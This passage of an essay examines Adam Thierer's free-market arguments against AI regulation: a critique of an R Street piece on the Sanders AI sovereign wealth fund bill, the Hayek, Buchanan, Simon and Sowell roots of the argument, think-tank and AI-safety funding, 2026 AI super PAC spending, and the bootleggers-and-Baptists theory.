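Warnings that regulation will destroy an industry are fear appeals too. Thierer told Congress in May 2025 that costly, contradictory regulation was "a sure-fire recipe for destroying a technological revolution". He and Nicholas Thielman were blunter in R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026), about a bill to give the public half of the largest AI companies. Their warning fits the scheme that Thierer took from Walton:

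- Fearful situation premise: China leads the world in AI, and America loses jobs and life-enriching inventions.
- Conditional premise: if Congress passes the bill, this will happen.
- Conclusion: Congress should reject the bill.

Thierer and Thielman's fear appeal against the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* gets a basic premise wrong. They wrote that the bill "levies the tax on their gross receipts", which would leave unprofitable companies with less money to reinvest. Under the bill, companies would pay in newly issued shares until the government held 50 percent of their equity. Gross receipts determine only which companies have to pay, and the threshold is more than $200 million a year from AI. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* describes this correctly, and so does American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*,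 which is also critical of the bill.

They could have made a stronger argument from the bill's text. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to give the government an equal number. Suppose a hypothetical company worth $100 billion, half owned by the government, raised $10 billion from new investors at a fair price. It would then be worth $110 billion. The government would own $55 billion of that, the new investors $10 billion and the original owners $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. The government's representatives on the board could also put goals such as worker welfare ahead of the company's finances. Investors would have good reason to go elsewhere, and the leading AI companies depended heavily on outside money.

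Less investment could well slow American AI development, but whether China would then take the lead depends on how much investment fell, whether other funding replaced it and how fast Chinese companies progressed. Thierer and Thielman assert, without argument, that the bill would "hand China the lead".

The bill was also unlikely to become law under the Republican Congress of the time, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Thierer and Thielman anticipated this point, noting that President Trump and Sam Altman had shown interest in giving the public a stake in AI and arguing that the bill could make milder versions easier to pass. It is reasonable to oppose a bad idea before it becomes likely, and people who want precautions against an unlikely AI disaster reason in much the same way.

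The "death sentence" warning mostly fails the tests that Thierer and his colleagues apply to warnings about AI.

| Standard | Does the "death sentence" warning meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Solid evidence for the premises (the 2012 paper) | Partly | Public control would deter investors, but the article gets the tax wrong |
| "Actual harms, not hypothetical ones" (the 2024 primer) | No | The bill was only a proposal |
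| No scare tactics (the 2024 primer) | No | Apart from the title, the article calls the bill the "most radical and potentially destructive" technology legislation ever proposed |
| Highly probable harm (the 2016 book) | Not shown | It states the loss of the lead to China as a certainty, without an estimate |

Bernie Sanders did no better in his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, where he said that unchecked AI and robotics threatened the jobs, privacy and mental health of "every man, woman and child in America".

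Economists have measured the damage that broad rules like the GDPR do to small companies and investment, so Thierer's warning would pass the test for evidence if he limited it to those harms.

He could also defend the double standard by arguing that permissionless innovation puts the burden of proof on those who want a law, so their warnings need more evidence than warnings against one. That is a coherent rule for deciding what Congress should do when nobody knows the answer, but it doesn't make the prediction about China more likely to be true.

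## The ideology and money behind the argument

Thierer puts the burden of proof on people who want new laws because he doubts that governments know enough to write good ones and suspects the motives of many who ask for them. He took both ideas from earlier free-market thinkers. The think tanks that have employed him depend on foundations, rich individuals and companies, some of which would profit from lighter regulation. Critics often cite that money as a reason to dismiss the argument, and Thierer and his allies say much the same about the funders of AI safety work.

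### Where the ideas came from

The point about knowledge goes back to the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns local circumstances nobody writes down. Prices let people use it anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why. No central planner could gather all that information in time. Advocates of permissionless innovation extend the argument to inventions, saying that officials can't know beforehand which uses of a technology will prove valuable, so they should let people try them.

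Hayek's argument is weaker where prices leave out risks. The price of a product may not reflect the danger it poses to strangers, because the company may never have to pay for it. Knowledge about the most powerful AI models also isn't widely scattered. A few companies hold most of it, and a government could require them to share it. Hayek himself accepted some safety rules, writing in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that restrictions on poisonous substances were compatible with a competitive market if their advantages exceeded their costs.

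The suspicion about motives comes from public choice theory. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who founded it and later taught at George Mason University, analysed politicians and officials as people who pursue votes, budgets and careers. Economists in this tradition expect a small group with a lot to gain from a rule to lobby harder than a large public whose members each lose a little. This helps explain why someone might exaggerate a threat to get a law passed. But AI companies are also a small group with a lot to gain from the absence of a rule, while the risk of an accident is spread over everyone else. The theory therefore gives as much reason to expect too little safety regulation as too much.

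Thierer's optimism owes a lot to the economist Julian Simon, a senior fellow at the Cato Institute. Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that shortages raise prices and so reward people for finding substitutes, which usually leaves everyone better off than before. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would fall over the next decade, and he won. In a passage Thierer quotes, Simon observed that interest groups warn the public about shortages but "no one has the same stake in trying to convince us" that the prospects are good. That may have been true of timber, but companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars have every reason to advertise the benefits of AI.

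Thierer's view of intellectuals draws on *The Vision of the Anointed* (1995) by the economist Thomas Sowell, who thought that twentieth-century campaigns for bigger government had four things in common. Intellectuals announced a great danger that the masses had not noticed, called for urgent government action, and wanted the government to curb the behaviour of the many on the advice of the few. They also dismissed opposing arguments as uninformed, irresponsible or badly motivated.

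The worry about AI doesn't fit the first of these well, since half of Americans say they are more concerned than excited about it. The last is awkward for Thierer because he attributes his opponents' views to nostalgia, elitism and a desire for funding, which comes close to the kind of dismissal Sowell complained about.

### Thierer's employers

Thierer worked in the 1990s at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and then ran telecommunications studies at the libertarian Cato Institute. He moved to the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a technology think tank that relied on contributions from technology, telephone and media companies, and became its president. The foundation published much of his early work on video games, parental controls and age verification. In July 2009 he wrote about "techno-panics" for the magazine of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which brings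 state legislators together with companies. After the foundation closed in 2010, he went to Mercatus, and in 2022 he moved to R Street.

Several of these employers took money from the foundations of Charles Koch and his family, who own Koch, Inc., an industrial company with large oil and gas interests. *Right-wing groups receiving major grants from the Koch Family Foundations*, a list compiled by the left-wing newsletter Hightower Lowdown, reports that from 1976 to 2007 the foundations gave $13.3 million to Cato, $8.0 million to Mercatus and $3.3 million to Heritage.

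Thierer's views changed little as he moved between employers, which suggests that they hired him for views he already held, not that anyone paid him to adopt them.

### Grants to the think tanks

American charities file tax returns, but the public version generally doesn't name a think tank's major donors, as KochDocs' *990s from Charles Koch's Network of Foundations and Organizations* explains. Foundations do have to list the grants they make, so outsiders can reconstruct part of a think tank's income from its funders' returns. Gifts from individuals and directly from companies don't show up there.

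Mercatus received $259.0 million in recorded grants from 2021 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*. About 95 percent of this came through two intermediaries: $210.9 million through the George Mason University Foundation, which raises money for the university, and $34.5 million through Vanguard Charitable, a fund that passes on gifts from unnamed donors.

Grantable's *George Mason University Foundation Inc* shows that the Charles Koch Foundation supplied $64.8 million of the $96.5 million in grants recorded for the university's foundation from 2023 to 2025. Google co-founder Sergey Brin's family foundation gave $4.9 million. Some or all of either gift could have gone to other parts of the university, such as its law school, so neither figure measures support for Mercatus. A clearer tie between Mercatus and the Charles Koch Foundation is Brian Hooks, who ran Mercatus before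 he became head of the foundation in 2014, according to InfluenceWatch.

R Street's recorded funding looks quite different. Grantable's *R Street Institute* lists $28.3 million from 58 funders between 2018 and 2025:

- the Hewlett Foundation gave $7.1 million;
- the Knight Foundation gave $2.1 million, including $800,000 in 2024 for technology policy research on the quality of online information;
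- the Charles Koch Institute gave $935,000, about 3 percent of the total, between 2020 and 2022;
- the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, gave $18,743 in 2024.

Many of the grants were for work on clean energy, elections or criminal justice, so they are little evidence of who pays for R Street's work on AI. The Packard Foundation's $600,000, for example, was for a programme on governance. R Street says in *About R Street* that it accepts no government funding. It links to its tax returns there but doesn't list its donors.

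Much of R Street's funding is unrecorded. InfluenceWatch, which is run by conservative researchers, calculated that left-leaning foundations supplied 71 percent of R Street's foundation support from 2012 to 2017, but only 26 percent of all its contributions and grants. Foundations of all kinds therefore gave about 37 percent of the total (26 divided by 71). The other 63 percent came from donors such as individuals and companies, and how much of that came from technology companies is unknown.

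Least is known about the Abundance Institute. It had revenue of $7.1 million in 2024, according to Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*. Its founder, Christopher Koopman, helped launch a policy centre at Utah State University, and the Charles Koch Foundation gave that university $5.0 million in 2023 and 2024. Neil Chilson, the institute's AI policy specialist, used to work for the Koch network's grantmaking arm. LittleSis' *Neil Chilson*, a page in a database of political connections, calls the institute "Koch-backed". The two men's careers make that plausible, but they don't show how much Koch money the institute receives, and the $5.0 million went to the university, not the institute.

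Koch, Inc. has a commercial interest in AI policy. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) reports that the company's property arm has begun building data centres, which need huge amounts of electricity. Americans for Prosperity, a political group that Koch created, told the federal government in March 2025 that the states' AI proposals "are couched in fear of the technology". It also asked for less red tape for companies that supply data centres with power. This is the technopanic argument, and Koch's company could profit if the government accepted it.

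Not all of these writers' positions suit companies. In 2013 Thierer criticised Google and Microsoft for each pushing regulators to act against the other, which he called "crony capitalism".

### Who pays for AI safety work

The free-market writers point out that the other side has funders too. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety research and advocacy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2024 it had given more than $300 million to reduce risks from advanced AI. This included about $5.2 million in 2022 for the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the following year. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

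Some of the money reached Congress. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of technology fellows in Senate offices. Critics feared the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner. The fellows may have given good advice, but legislators should know who pays their advisers, whichever side the advisers favour.

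Conservatives have made similar complaints about state laws. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* traces the funding of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, to the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Encode's founder had already disclosed this funding in 2023.

Open Philanthropy published most of its grants with their amounts, so its influence is easier to trace than an anonymous donor's. It has its own possible conflict of interest, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, a company that supports some of the regulation his grantees want.

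### The super PACs

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but it can accept money from a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it and argue for stronger safeguards. Election records compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First* give an outline of both networks:

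| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC spending on candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest known sources | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Brockman and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million to the linked nonprofit; Anthropic staff, about $3.2 million |
| Linked nonprofit with undisclosed donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

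The networks' own totals are much larger than these figures. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future said in April 2026 that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The election records show $80.8 million. The rest may include pledges and gifts to Build American AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network routed over $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

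Public First's money is just as hard to trace. By June 2026 its nonprofit claimed to have raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic and $60 million from other donors, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its gift on elections. The nonprofit still passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in one quarter. That money could have come from other donors, but Anthropic's gift may have made it easier to spare.

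Meta also kept money in reserve. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, listed two of its committees that were dormant that June, one with $45 million and the other with $20 million.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and other groups spent between $13 million and $19 million for him, depending on which groups are counted. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Lasher told the AI companies that he would not be taking "cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

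The general election went badly too. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the crypto and AI industries' money in competitive races had backed losers. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The money may still have helped. Some losers might have done worse without it, and donations to candidates in safe seats can earn goodwill from future members of Congress.

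*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes advertisements that did little to spread the case against regulation. They presented a Utah Democrat as having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, and a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters learned nothing about AI policy from them. The think tanks and Leading the Future want similar laws, but that isn't evidence that one pays the other, and they try to influence Congress in different ways.

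### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for federal regulators, explained in 1983 how moral campaigners and profiteers can support the same law without cooperating. His example was a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, gain from it because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers have money to spend on keeping it.

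Thierer says the coalition "often" uses fear tactics. Yandle's theory doesn't depend on fear, and it explains why a law gets support, not whether the law is good. Sunday drinking might do serious harm even though bootleggers profit from a ban on Sunday alcohol sales.

In AI policy, people who sincerely fear a catastrophe resemble the Baptists. Anthropic could be a bootlegger if regulation burdened its rivals more than itself, and so could auditors and safety-testing companies, which would gain customers from mandatory checks. The details of a law are a better test of whether a company fits this role than the company's statements. California's SB 53 mainly affects the largest developers, so it does little to protect Anthropic from start-ups. It might still help Anthropic against other large companies, which would have to match the safety framework Anthropic had already published. A licensing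 system would fit the theory better, because an established company can afford a long approval process more easily than a newcomer.

Anthropic also asked for weaker penalties in SB 1047. A company trying to make regulation as expensive as possible for everyone would not have done that, but one that wanted mild rules it could easily meet might have.

Yandle wrote about coalitions in favour of regulation, but the pattern fits the campaign against AI regulation just as well. Thierer and his colleagues oppose AI regulation on the principle of permissionless innovation, while investors in AI companies have financial reasons to oppose the same laws. Weiss-Blatt's categories of panic promoters cover people who profit from alarm, but the 2024 primer has no category for people who profit from reassurance.

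Baptists and bootleggers can sometimes be told apart when their interests diverge. A bootlegger would accept a bad law that helped business. Thierer rejected the online safety trade, which offered AI companies some federal preemption, and he defended Anthropic, a company he accuses of spreading panic. Both positions suggest that he is a Baptist. Hinton's departure from Google suggests the same about him, on the other side of the debate.

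### What a payment can show

Funding can affect a debate without changing anyone's mind. If ten out of a hundred economists oppose a new law and a donor pays all ten to write about it full time, legislators will hear far more from them than their numbers justify, even if all ten are honest. For the same reason, if R Street and the seven other groups that sent Newsom a veto letter chose their staff for similar opinions, the letter is less persuasive than eight independent judgments would be.

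Some evidence suggests that donors want a say in this choice. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that George Mason University had given the Charles Koch Foundation a role in hiring decisions in exchange for donations, according to DeSmog's *Mercatus Center, George Mason University*. But when the Center for Public Integrity interviewed 20 officials at universities that took Koch money, most were adamant that it did not affect teaching. They had an obvious reason to say so, and they were talking about teaching rather than hiring.

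Medicine has better data on how funding affects conclusions. Lundh and colleagues found in a 2017 Cochrane review that drug and device studies were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. Think tanks may well face similar pressure, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI policy.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a funder's interest should count. Suppose an impartial group criticises 80 percent of bad bills and 20 percent of good ones, while a committed group criticises 95 percent of bad bills and 90 percent of good ones. If a reader starts by giving a bill an even chance of being bad, criticism from the impartial group raises that chance to 80 percent. Criticism from the committed group raises it to only about 51 percent, because that group would probably have criticised the bill even if it were good.

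When a group is committed to opposing AI regulation, its criticism of a bill is nearly worthless as evidence, but the criticism doesn't make the bill more likely to be good. A critic who learns that Koch money supports Mercatus therefore has reason to ignore opinions Mercatus offers without supporting arguments, but not to believe the opposite. The same is true of a safety group whose donors want it to find dangers.

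An argument with evidence is different because readers can check the evidence. Anyone who reads the Sanders bill can see that Thierer and Thielman were wrong about how it would tax AI companies. Readers could also check the reports that Brito and Watkins cited on the blackouts in Brazil, and those reports supported Mercatus's position. Knowing who funded the authors would not have helped with either check.

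Motive is still useful for deciding what to check first. Thierer cites the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that depends partly on public money and repeatedly said that online child pornography was a $20 billion-a-year business. Its funding gave it a reason to choose a high number, but the claim lost credibility only when a *Wall Street Journal* columnist asked for evidence and the center could not produce any. If it had produced good evidence, its need for donations would not have mattered.
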